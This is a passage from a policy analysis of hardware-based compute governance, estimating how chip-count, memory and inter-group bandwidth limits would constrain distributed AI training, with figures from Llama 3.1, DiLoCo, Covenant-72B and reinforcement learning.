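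Rules on speed or links don't limit how long a run can last. Over five years at peak, 128 H100s would perform 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. Few developers would choose to train that slowly today. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a developer who started two years later could match a slow run with about a ninth of the compute. But their treaty would restrict the research behind that progress as well as ban large runs. If the restriction worked, developers would gain less by waiting, so the treaty might make long runs more attractive.

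### Speed or memory as the unit

The obvious fix is to limit the group's combined speed, n × r, instead of its number of chips. The maker of a fixed set knows how fast its chips are when it writes the membership list, so it could list fewer chips when they are faster.

Scher and colleagues do this with their limit of 16 H100-equivalents. They require monitoring of any cluster whose combined speed exceeds 15,824 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or whose accelerator memory exceeds 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. They estimate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which runs need approval, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. These times match the 16-bit peak in the table because 8-bit numbers double the speed and 50% utilisation halves it.

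The limit of 16 is a compromise between tightness and the work of finding chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own more, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. Inspectors could easily find a datacentre with 100,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They accept that the limit may have to fall to eight.

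The table below shows the largest number of chips that could stay unmonitored under each test. A cluster that meets either test is monitored, so the lower number applies. The Blackwell Ultra figures come from the datasheet for NVIDIA's GB300 rack, which has the same 16-bit speed as the GB200 but about 50% more memory.

| Chip | Most chips under the speed test | Most chips under the memory test |
|---|---|---|
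| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| Blackwell | 6 | 6 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 6 | 4 |
| Rubin | 3 | 4 |
| TPU v5p | 34 | 12 |

A speed limit still depends on the number format. The draft's alternative measure, Total Processing Performance, multiplies a chip's speed by the length of its numbers in bits to make different formats comparable. This works for the H100, whose 8-bit and 16-bit scores are almost the same. But Rubin scores 64,000 in 16-bit arithmetic and 140,000 in 8-bit, against the H100's 15,824, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. One Rubin chip therefore counts as either about four or nearly nine H100s. Under the higher count, an owner couldn't link even two Rubin chips without monitoring.

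This approach would also stop working once a single chip exceeded the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If chip speeds grow 1.6-fold a year, that would happen about three years after Rubin on the 16-bit count and little more than a year after Rubin on the other count. The authority would then have to monitor single chips, cap their speed or raise the limit.

Memory is a steadier unit than speed because a gigabyte is the same size whatever the number format, and capacity has grown more slowly. Rubin has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but nearly nine times its 8-bit speed. Memory also limits the size of the model that a group can train. At two bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB would hold the weights of a model with 640 billion parameters, but training must also store gradients and the optimiser's running averages, so the practical maximum is perhaps 100 billion. Some of this data can be kept in the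 server's ordinary memory, though this slows training.

A memory limit alone doesn't bound compute, because memory does not appear in n × r × T. A maker could design a fast chip with little memory, and a group of them could run a small model indefinitely. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed and include it to hinder training spread across several small clusters. Under data parallelism, less memory per cluster means a smaller model. Using both tests, as they do, seems better than relying on either alone. The memory limit burdens anyone who needs a lot of memory for permitted work, especially companies that run large models for users.

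### When groups cooperate

Everything so far assumes that a group trains alone. If K groups of the same size can work on one model, the ceiling becomes:

C ≤ K × n × r × T × e

The efficiency of cooperation, e, is the share of the groups' combined computation that is as useful as computation on one well-connected machine. If e is 1, isolating the groups makes no difference. If e is 1/K, all K groups together achieve no more than one would alone, so the owner has no reason to combine them. The law would count every operation, useful or not, so e measures the share of the total that contributes to the danger the law is meant to limit.

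If groups could work together with no loss of efficiency, about 25 groups of 128 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. Those 3,200 chips would cost roughly $100 million at the 2025 price. Two groups of 16 would be enough for 10^24. Google already offers a way to combine groups, called Multislice. Google Cloud says v5p customers can use it to run one job on 18,432 chips, three times the largest single slice.

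Scher and Thiergart describe almost exactly the group considered here, with 128 chips, fast links between them, and enough outside bandwidth for users' text but not for training gradients. They also considered exempting datacentres with few chips from monitoring, but warned that several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Even without cooperating, a single site of 5,000 H100s could reach 10^26 in under eight months at peak.

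How small the efficiency e must be depends on the number of groups, K. An owner with 200,000 H100s, as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025, could form 1,562 groups of 128. If they ran at peak speed for a year, e would have to stay under 1.6% to keep them below 10^26 FLOP and under 0.16% to keep them below 10^25. No value of e would keep them below 10^24, because one group passes that alone. As K rises, e has to fall at least as fast, because with e fixed at 1%, 2,500 groups could still reach 10^26 FLOP in a year.

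No chip can determine K. Scher and colleagues address this with legal rules that forbid owners to network small clusters together or move them between sites to avoid monitoring, and that ask governments to make reasonable efforts to track chip sales. These measures need the inspectors and records that local rules are supposed to replace. Without such measures, the ceiling depends on e, and the only local way to keep e low is to limit how much data a group can send and receive.

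## How slow must the links between groups be?

The bandwidth limit between groups must be high enough for permitted work but too low for shared training. A group answering users' questions only has to send and receive text, while groups training one model together have to exchange gradients or activations, which are far larger. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated both kinds of traffic and arrived at a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second) in each direction. They offered the figure as an illustration of the method and warned that a real limit would need much more work with AI developers.

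### Gradients and text

Scher and Thiergart's example is Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s, divided into 128 sets of 128. Each set held one copy of the model, split across its chips by tensor and pipeline parallelism, and the 128 copies shared the work by data parallelism. Scher and Thiergart use the set of 128 as their group because it is also large enough for efficient inference (running a finished model for users).

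Each training step processed about 16.8 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 4.1×10^19 FLOP, which 16,384 chips achieving 400 trillion FLOP/s each finish in 6.2 seconds. Every group must then send its gradients and receive the average. With 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is about 810 GB in each direction per step, or 131 GB/s.

Scher and Thiergart wanted a low estimate of training traffic, and this one is low for two reasons. It assumes gradients are sent as two-byte numbers, but Meta's engineers summed them in four-byte numbers. It also assumes a central server that collects and averages the gradients, so each group sends one copy and receives one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) showed in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that without that server, each participant must receive almost two numbers per parameter per step.

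For text, Scher and Thiergart wanted a high estimate of the data rate. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read prompts at about 5,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 128 GPUs would read 40,000 tokens, or 85 KB, per second. Writing answers is slower and needs about 17 KB/s. As a check, they also calculated that a group reads 45 KB of text per second during training.

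Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as text. In the Llama run, each group read 131,072 tokens per step and then sent 405 billion numbers, about three million per token. This ratio grows with model size and shrinks when groups process more text between exchanges. Developers are already using larger batches. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a similarly sized model, with 400 billion parameters, trained on batches of up to 134 million tokens, eight times Llama's.

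### From 131 GB/s to 1 Mb/s

A limit just below 131 GB/s would achieve little, because developers can train with much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart allow for groups compressing their updates 100-fold and exchanging them once every 100 steps instead of every step. Both factors come from experiments on much smaller models or on fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that multiplying them is imprecise. With both reductions, a group would send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. It could keep computing during the transfer, so a link of that speed would not slow it down.

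They then chose a limit about 100 times lower, 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s). Each exchange would take 18 hours instead of ten minutes, and a 90-day run would take about 25 years. They aim to make large training runs too slow to be worth attempting, and they say explicitly that the limit would not make such runs impossible.

The limit is also only about 1.5 times the estimated text traffic, because low-communication training at 13.1 MB/s uses just 154 times the bandwidth of text at 85 KB/s, and the hundredfold slowdown divides that ratio by 100.

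The bandwidth figures in official proposals are much higher than low-communication training needs on these assumptions. If the American proposal of 1 GB/s applied to each chip, a group of 128 could exchange 128 GB/s, almost exactly what Llama's uncompressed gradients required. If it applied to the whole group, it would slow that run about 130-fold but still allow 76 times the bandwidth that low-communication training needs. The 25 Gbit/s test in the treaty draft is about 240 times that need, so machines that the draft treats as separate clusters might still be able to train together.

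Ordinary datacentre networks are faster still. Meta linked its H100s at 400 Gbit/s per chip, which gives a group of 128 about 49 times the bandwidth its gradients needed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled the scaling of training on current hardware and found that data movement begins to significantly reduce utilisation only in three-month runs above about 10^28 FLOP. An effective limit must be several orders of magnitude below the bandwidth datacentres normally install.

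### How much compute a slow link permits

The ceiling for cooperating groups contained an unknown efficiency, e. A bandwidth limit gives a way to estimate it. Suppose that each group may send b bytes per second and has to send S bytes at every exchange. In a run of T seconds, the groups can exchange updates b × T / S times. If together they perform F operations between exchanges, their total is:

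C ≈ F × b × T / S

How slow the links must be does not depend on the number of groups, K. Every group has to send an update for the whole model, so adding groups does not make the exchanges any faster.

For Llama at 1 Mb/s, F is 100 steps of 4.1×10^19 FLOP, S is 8.1 GB, and the groups could complete about 485 exchanges in a year, for a total of 2×10^24 FLOP. One isolated group running at Llama's actual speed would reach 1.6×10^24 FLOP in the same year. All 128 groups together would do about as much computation as 1.2 isolated groups, so their owner would gain little from connecting them.

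The formula's weak point is F, which the hardware does not fix. Groups could process more text between exchanges, and those operations would also count toward the legal threshold. But each update builds on the last, and beyond a certain batch size extra text improves an update very little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph include this critical batch size among the basic constraints on scaling. They conclude that much larger runs would need either bigger batches, which sparse models (explained below) might make possible, or models with fewer, wider layers. Bigger batches would also make a bandwidth limit less restrictive. The formula therefore bounds useful compute under a given training method, but not the raw number of operations.

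### When activations cross the link

Pipeline parallelism between groups needs much less bandwidth than data parallelism, because the volume of activations depends on the amount of text, not the number of parameters. Llama represents each token between layers as 16,384 two-byte numbers, or 33 KB, while the token itself takes 17 bits. Activations take up about 15,000 times as much space as text, and the gradients that travel back double the total. Scher and Thiergart put the gap at 1,000-fold or more, still far below the 1.5-million-fold gap for data parallelism.

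In one example, an operator claims that 128 groups of 128 H100s are serving users, but the groups are actually training one model 128 times as deep as Llama, with one slice in each group. The example assumes that the model represents each token as only 5,000 numbers, which favours the violator. Each token takes up 80,000 bits, so a 1 Mb/s link can carry 12.5 tokens per second. The Llama run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second. Even if compression and other improvements made the link 100 times as effective, training would run at 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than the Llama run.

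The division is correct, but the example also overstates how many tokens the violator can process. A group in the middle of the chain has to send activations forward and gradients back, so its 1 Mb/s of outgoing traffic supports only half as many.

The comparison with Llama also exaggerates the slowdown. A model 128 times as deep needs about 128 times as much arithmetic per token, so even with unlimited links the same chips would process only about 20,000 tokens per second. After allowing for traffic in both directions, the compressed run performs operations about 33 times more slowly than it would without the limit. In a year it could perform about 6×10^24 FLOP, above the treaty draft's ceiling.

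That run would still produce a poor model. In a year, it would process only about 20 billion tokens to train about 52 trillion parameters. Meta used 40 times as many tokens, 800 billion, just to teach Llama to handle long documents. Scher and Thiergart are probably right that this approach wouldn't produce a frontier model, but the shortage of text is a better reason than the speed comparison. The example also shows that a run can pass a compute threshold without producing a dangerous model.

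For a model of ordinary shape, the limit is much tighter. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters that uses 33 billion of them for each token and represents each token as 7,168 numbers between layers. At 1 Mb/s, even with 100-fold compression, groups that divided this model between them would perform fewer than a tenth as many operations per second as a single H100 at its peak.

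Scher and Thiergart warn that activations grow more slowly than models do, so training a much larger model this way would need only modestly more bandwidth. A.X K2 is an example, with 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama but activations less than half as large. Scher and Thiergart add that sparse designs might allow stronger compression.

### A 2026 model on a 2026 rack

Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. Most of the large open-weight models of 2026 have a sparse design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. The largest identified in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) is Kimi K3, whose developer published the weights in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Sparsity increases training traffic relative to arithmetic, because the groups have to exchange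 gradients for all 2.8 trillion parameters but do arithmetic with only 104 billion per token.

Copper links limit most fast-link groups to a single rack of about 72 to 144 GPUs, according to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), but each GPU now handles far more text than an H100. In the MLPerf inference results of April 2026, four of NVIDIA's GB300 racks together processed 2.5 million tokens per second, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. That is about 620,000 tokens per second per rack. The Decoder reports that the model was DeepSeek-R1 and that this was the offline test, which measures throughput without a user waiting for each answer. At 18 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary the size of A.X K2's, a single rack would need about 11 Mb/s for text alone, 11 times the proposed limit.

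The training calculation requires an assumed step length. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, used 10 seconds when they repeated the calculation for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Ten seconds is also reasonable for K3, since about 116 GB300 racks at 40% utilisation would take that long to process a batch as large as Trinity Large's. The table applies the same 10,000-fold saving to all three models and gives traffic in one direction.

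| | Llama 3.1 405B on 128 H100s | DeepSeek-R1 on 72 GPUs | Kimi K3 on a GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed gradients | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s | 560 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | 13.4 MB/s | 56 MB/s |
| Text | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
| Gap before the saving | 1.5 million | 93,000 | 400,000 |
| Gap after the saving | 154 | 9 | 40 |
| Limit for a 100-fold slowdown | 1 Mb/s | 1.1 Mb/s | 4.5 Mb/s |
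| Bandwidth needed for text | 0.7 Mb/s | 11.5 Mb/s | 11 Mb/s |

The Llama column is the only one where a limit could slow training 100-fold without also slowing a rack that was serving users at full speed. A limit just high enough to carry the text served to users would slow low-communication training about 40-fold for K3 and 9-fold for DeepSeek-R1. *HyPAIC* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.6 trillion parameters, which would put it between the two, at about 23-fold.

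The K3 column probably understates the gap, because its text rate comes from DeepSeek-R1. K3 uses about three times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from the same developer, so a rack would probably process fewer K3 tokens than the column assumes. If throughput fell to a third, the gap would be about 120, and a limit of 4.5 Mb/s would be just enough to carry the text.

A slowdown smaller than the target of 100 may still be enough, because that target is a matter of judgement and a compute threshold requires a limit on the total. At 11 Mb/s, the formula allows the 116 racks to perform about 6.6×10^24 FLOP of joint training on K3 in a year. One rack at 40% utilisation would perform 2.3×10^24 alone, so the 116 connected racks would do about as much training as three separate ones. The joint total is below the European and Californian thresholds, though a single rack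 can already reach the treaty draft's ceiling.

Text compression would restore most of the lost room. Scher and Thiergart believe developers could compress tokens to less than one bit each. A rack would then need only about 0.6 Mb/s for text, and the gap for K3 would grow to about 700. Compression that strong would probably need a language model at both ends of the link to predict the text. If an authority relied on it, every customer's system would have to support it.

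Larger groups and faster chips would make the problem worse. A group's text traffic grows in proportion to its number of chips, while the gradients it has to send depend only on the size of the model. The photonics paper describes optical links that could join more than 1,152 GPUs. A group of 1,152 would produce 16 times the text traffic of a GB300 rack, which would reduce the gap for K3 to a factor of between two and three.

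Chips are also getting faster. In September 2026, NVIDIA reported that its Rubin rack had up to 3.7 times the throughput of its GB300 rack. If training steps stayed at 10 seconds, that speedup would cut K3's gap to about 11, but faster chips would probably also shorten the steps, which would restore part of the gap.

### What the calculation assumes

Small experiments support the view that training needs much faster links than inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two machines, each with two A100 GPUs, and found that ordinary training sent an average of 2 to 3 GB/s between them, while answering text queries sent about 10 KB/s. They suggest a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s. However, their estimate for a 72-GPU rack is 1.4 MB/s (about 11 Mb/s), slightly above that range, and tests on four older GPUs running small models can't establish what a production datacentre needs.

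In their tests, generating one 1024×1024 image every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 KB/s, more than five times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Short videos needed less bandwidth because each one took much longer to compute. Scher and Thiergart had warned that a limit based on text might prevent a group from serving images, audio or video.

Some training looks like inference, which is a more serious problem for a compute threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and a comparatively small amount of conventional training then adjusts it based on how good they were. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a bandwidth limit may not stop reinforcement learning, or methods that train only a small part of the weights. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. Groups could generate this text separately, even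 if the limit left only enough bandwidth for text. California counts compute for reinforcement learning toward its threshold, but the traffic between groups would reveal little of that compute.

Besides blocking the ordinary communication routes, Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that blocks radio signals, in case someone has hidden a transmitter inside. They note that a link as fast as a 5G phone's, about 500 Mb/s, could be enough for a group to join a distributed run.

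### A permanent limit or a changeable one

Scher and Thiergart prefer a limit that people can change. Their network equipment would have a physical switch with two positions, one for about 1 Mbit/s and one for normal speeds such as 400 Gbit/s, and inspectors and cameras would check its position. Governments could change the setting if large training runs became safe. They would also find it easier to leave the agreement, which could make them more willing to join. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the ease of leaving is also a weakness, and compare it to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A limit intended to last for decades would have to be more permanent, though over that period a determined country could also build its own chips without the limit.

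*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts physical separation of groups with limits that makers build into the chips. A built-in limit suits local rules better because it needs no network inspections or contact with an authority. But the maker has to choose a limit that will suit the chip for its whole working life, and the right limit changes quickly. Text traffic is 16 times higher for a GB300 rack than for the 128 H100s in the original calculation. Software can raise this traffic even after the chips are sold. NVIDIA reports that new software alone increased the GB300 rack's throughput by up to 2.7 times between two rounds of the benchmark.

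A maker could allow for this growth by setting the permanent limit higher. For a GB300 rack, a limit of ten times the present text traffic would be about 110 Mb/s, or 14 MB/s. That limit would slow low-communication training of K3 only about fourfold and would not slow training of a Llama-sized model. If training methods later needed less communication, nobody could lower the limit on chips already in use.

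A more immediate problem with a strict permanent limit is that a group would need about 75 days just to load Llama's weights at 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart would allow a short period of fast traffic, perhaps once every 48 hours. If data could move in both directions during that period, groups could also use it to exchange updates.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model is a one-way transfer, unlike training. This suggests allowing fast traffic into a group but only slow traffic out. Each group has to send out its gradients or activations before another group can use them, so a slow outgoing link is enough to hold back joint training. A maker could build this rule into the hardware permanently, and models would still load at normal speed. But the rule would need testing, and it would not help with the growing volume of text that a rack sends to its users.

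Makers could also combine the two approaches by building a permanent ceiling into the hardware and letting an authority adjust a second limit below it. As with the adjustable cap on links, the authority could tighten this second limit only if permissions expired, so owners would need to renew them regularly. How often the authority would need to tighten the limit depends on how quickly developers learn to train with less communication.

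## How far does training that needs little communication loosen the limit?

The less data groups of chips need to exchange to train one model, the lower a bandwidth limit must be. Developers have been reducing that amount since 2023, mostly for commercial reasons. The largest runs need more power than one site can easily supply, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so companies want to spread a run over several sites. A run on one tightly connected machine also stalls whenever a chip fails, which happens more often as machines grow. Developers would therefore have reason to keep reducing communication even if no government limited the links between chips.

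### Training apart and averaging

Many of the new methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It is a form of data parallelism, so each group holds a complete copy of the model. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe a round of training as follows:

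1. All groups start from identical weights, and each has its own share of the training text.
2. Each group takes H ordinary training steps by itself, using only its internal links.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which gives the distance and direction it has moved.
4. The groups average these differences. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and every group begins the next round from the result.

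Each round exchanges as much data as one gradient exchange in ordinary data parallelism, but only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Charles and colleagues set H to 30 in most of their experiments and tried values up to 300. Loss, the model's error in predicting text, rose as H grew beyond 1, but less so for larger models. They concede that the theory is incomplete, because the averaged difference is generally not the gradient of any function.

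In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) reduced the traffic further. They divided the model into fragments and exchanged one at a time, which replaced a burst of data with a steadier flow. Groups kept training while a fragment was in transit and merged the result a few steps later. Each number in an update took only four bits.

In simulations, ordinary data parallelism needed links of 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s between sites to spend 95% of the time computing, for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters respectively. The new method needed 1 to 5 Gbit/s for all three. Real models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained with the new method on two groups of chips, reached quality similar to data parallelism.

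Training during a transfer is less robust than the other two changes. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training with this feature alone diverged on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. This suggests that the fragments are needed for stability. The instability matters little for a bandwidth limit, because computing during transfers can at most double a run's speed compared with doing the two in turn.

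*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a way to train without making groups of chips keep pace with one another. A central program on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever groups are ready and doesn't wait for the rest. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a system split into eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism.

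The real training behind these figures used roughly a thousand chips. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight groups and 70.1 with data parallelism. Sparse models also did about as well with the method as with data parallelism, and it could combine two generations of TPU. Groups do not have to be identical, or even reliable, to train together.

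### The cost of adding groups

The earlier ceiling for cooperating groups, K × n × r × T × e, did not give a value for the efficiency e, the share of their combined computation that is as useful as computation on one machine. Charles and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on e. They trained models on one to eight groups and compared the loss with that of data parallelism, using the same model size and amount of text. A positive difference in loss means the separate groups did worse.

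| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of groups and shrinks as models get larger. Even a 1% rise in loss is significant, because loss falls slowly with scale and winning back 1% takes a lot of compute. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results makes it possible to convert one into the other:

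loss ≈ 19.2 × W^−0.0985 × K^0.0116

Here W is the number of parameters and K is the number of groups. Doubling K raises the loss by 0.8%, which a developer could cancel by making the model 8.5% larger. The experiments used 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a larger model also trains on more text, and compute grows with the square of the model's size. Compute therefore rises by about 18% for each doubling of K. This makes e roughly K^−0.235, or 61% for eight groups, 32% for 128 and 18% for 1,562.

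The last number comes from the earlier example of an owner with 200,000 H100s in groups of 128. For those groups to stay below 10^26 FLOP of useful computation in a year, e had to be under 1.6%, but the estimate is 11 times higher. The estimate may also be too low for large models. At 10 billion parameters, going from one group to four raised the loss by only 0.24% per doubling. At that rate, e would be about 60% for 1,562 groups.

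Nobody has published a test with anywhere near 1,562 groups, and model quality might collapse long before that number, but an authority couldn't rely on this without evidence. On present evidence, the quality lost by dividing a run among groups gives little protection, so a limit has to work by slowing the exchanges between groups.

Adding groups also weakens a bandwidth limit slightly. In the formula for joint training over slow links, C ≈ F × b × T / S, the compute C is proportional to F, the computation that groups can usefully do between exchanges. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size grows by about 27% with each doubling of the number of groups. If that pattern continued, eight times as many groups could do about twice as much useful work between exchanges, so the same link would permit about twice the compute.

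### The largest demonstration

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the largest training run over ordinary internet connections with a published compute total. The run trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 4.8×10^23 FLOP.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did. About 17 groups on average, and at most 20, contributed to each round. Each group had at least eight Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) chips. Each round had 30 training steps in a fixed 20-minute window, followed by an exchange that took about 70 seconds. Each group sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to its weights, as two-bit values with their positions, and saved the rest for later rounds.

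Lidin and colleagues report that computing took up 94.5% of the time, but the batch size and the length of the window imply that the chips ran at about a fifth of their peak speed.

The finished model was comparable with older models from ordinary datacentres. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2, a model with 65 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6%, against 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B and 82.9% for K2. After fine-tuning, it did much worse than K2 on school mathematics, scoring 63.9% against 79.0%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their training data and methods, so these scores can't isolate the effect of slow links.

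| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^25 | Times below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Google's 5-billion-parameter test (2026) | 5 billion | 3×10^22 | 330 | 3,300 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8×10^23 | 21 | 208 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8 billion | 3.1×10^22 | 325 | 3,250 |

Covenant-72B used about half the compute that the treaty draft would allow. xAI's Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, could have done the same arithmetic in 80 minutes at half its peak speed. The Covenant-72B run was eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, an internet run from little more than a year earlier. If that growth continued, internet training would pass the European threshold in about two years, though two runs are not enough to establish a trend.

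Public evidence since March 2026 doesn't show that growth. Pluralis-8B, which *Agora* (2026) describes, was trained over the internet in May and June 2026 and used about a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's compute. 0G Labs (2026) claims an earlier record for a 107-billion-parameter model that it trained in July 2025 over 1 Gbit/s connections. The company bases this claim on the number of parameters, but calculating the compute also requires the number of tokens. It began retraining the model in public in March 2026.

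Companies have trained larger models across several datacentres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan's *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites are not public. These runs provide little evidence about training over slow links, because large companies can connect their own sites with fast optical fibre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) also distinguishes companies that link their own sites from people who pool chips over the internet. Even large companies may not need to spread training across many sites soon. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but forecasts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

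### Covenant-72B under a bandwidth limit

Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s allows for a 10,000-fold saving in traffic, and Covenant-72B tests that assumption on a real run.

Lidin and colleagues report a compression ratio of more than 146 relative to four-byte numbers, or about 73 relative to the two-byte numbers in Scher and Thiergart's calculation. With this compression and an exchange every 30 steps, a group sent about 2,200 times less data than in ordinary data parallelism. That is roughly a fifth of the saving that Scher and Thiergart allowed.

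The saving on incoming data was much smaller. Each group sent one update of about 2 GB per round but had to download every other group's update. With 20 groups, that is 38 GB per round, only about 115 times less than in data parallelism where a central server averages the gradients. Incoming traffic grows with the number of groups, so adding groups slows each exchange.

The published link speeds also seem to be wrong. Lidin and colleagues assume that a node downloads at no more than 500 Mb/s. At that speed, 38 GB would take about ten minutes instead of 70 seconds. The figures fit much better if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as fast. If so, the run needed better connections than the paper suggests.

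At 1 Mb/s in each direction, those downloads would take about 84 hours per round, and the run would be about 240 times slower. Training that took roughly 80 days would take more than 40 years. Each group actually received about 30 MB/s averaged over a whole round, well below the 1 GB/s in the American proposal and the 25 Gbit/s in the treaty draft.

The result is less reassuring if the rule slows only traffic out of a group and allows fast traffic in. Sending a 2 GB update at 1 Mb/s takes 4.4 hours, which would make the run about 13 times slower instead of 240 times. For a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same compression would produce an update of about 77 GB, which would take a week to send at 1 Mb/s. Even the one-way rule would therefore be a serious obstacle at that size.

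Longer intervals between exchanges could reduce the remaining margin. If an interval of 300 steps, the longest that Charles and colleagues tried, worked with compression like Covenant-72B's, groups would send about 22,000 times less data than in data parallelism. That is about twice the reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. They set their limit 100 times below the remaining requirement, so it would still slow a Llama-sized run about 45-fold. There is no published evidence that the combination works at that size.

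The margin is thinner if the limit has to rise to accommodate inference. A GB300 rack needs about 11 Mb/s for uncompressed text, and at that speed Covenant-72B would have taken about 22 times as long to train, or nearly five years. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that developers could still exceed training thresholds under a limit on cluster size, at extra cost, but this result comes from a simulation that extrapolates far beyond the scale anyone has tested.

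### Training that looks like inference

All these calculations concern training in which groups exchange gradients or weight updates. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation need much less communication. In both, a model generates text that it or another model later learns from. Generating the text is inference, which separate groups can do without communicating with one another.

Few developers publish how they divide compute between writing and learning, but operation counts give a rough estimate of writing's share. Ordinary training takes six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Writing a token takes only a forward pass. If a model learns once from every token it writes, writing accounts for a quarter of the operations. The share rises to 77% if developers discard most of the answers and the model learns from one token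 in ten.

These percentages are illustrative, not measurements of any real run. A bandwidth limit restricts only the learning, so if writing takes up half of a run's compute, the total can be twice what the limit permits for joint training. If writing takes up 77%, the total can be more than four times what the limit permits. For the writing itself, e is close to 1, because a hundred groups can write a hundred times as much text as one.

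A limit high enough to let customers' text through can't prevent this. The strictest limit proposed, 1 Mb/s, would let one group's link carry about 55,000 tokens per second at 18 bits per token, or 1.75 trillion in a year. That is more text than Covenant-72B's developers used for its entire training.

Reinforcement learning is somewhat easier to hinder than synthetic data generation, because the weights change as the model learns and the groups that write answers need new copies from time to time. Loading a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B at 1 Mb/s takes about 75 days, which would make frequent updates impractical unless developers could compress them heavily. A rule that slowed only outgoing traffic would not create this obstacle, since a writing group receives weights but sends out only text. A group that writes synthetic data can use the same weights throughout, so it would not be hindered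 whether the rule slowed traffic in both directions or only outgoing traffic.

Kryś and colleagues consider post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, particularly well suited to sites with weak connections, but actual results are mixed. The start-up Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning over the internet to produce a reasoning model, INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues cite later benchmark tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they add that the cause may be a general flaw in reinforcement learning methods rather than the use of separate sites.

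A chip cannot distinguish writing answers for reinforcement learning from answering customers' questions. In both cases, a group of chips receives prompts and sends out text. The operations are the same, and the traffic volumes can be too. The difference is in how someone later uses the text, which may happen in another building. An authority could tell the two apart only by examining the developer's records or tracing where the text went.

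### Do link limits still work?

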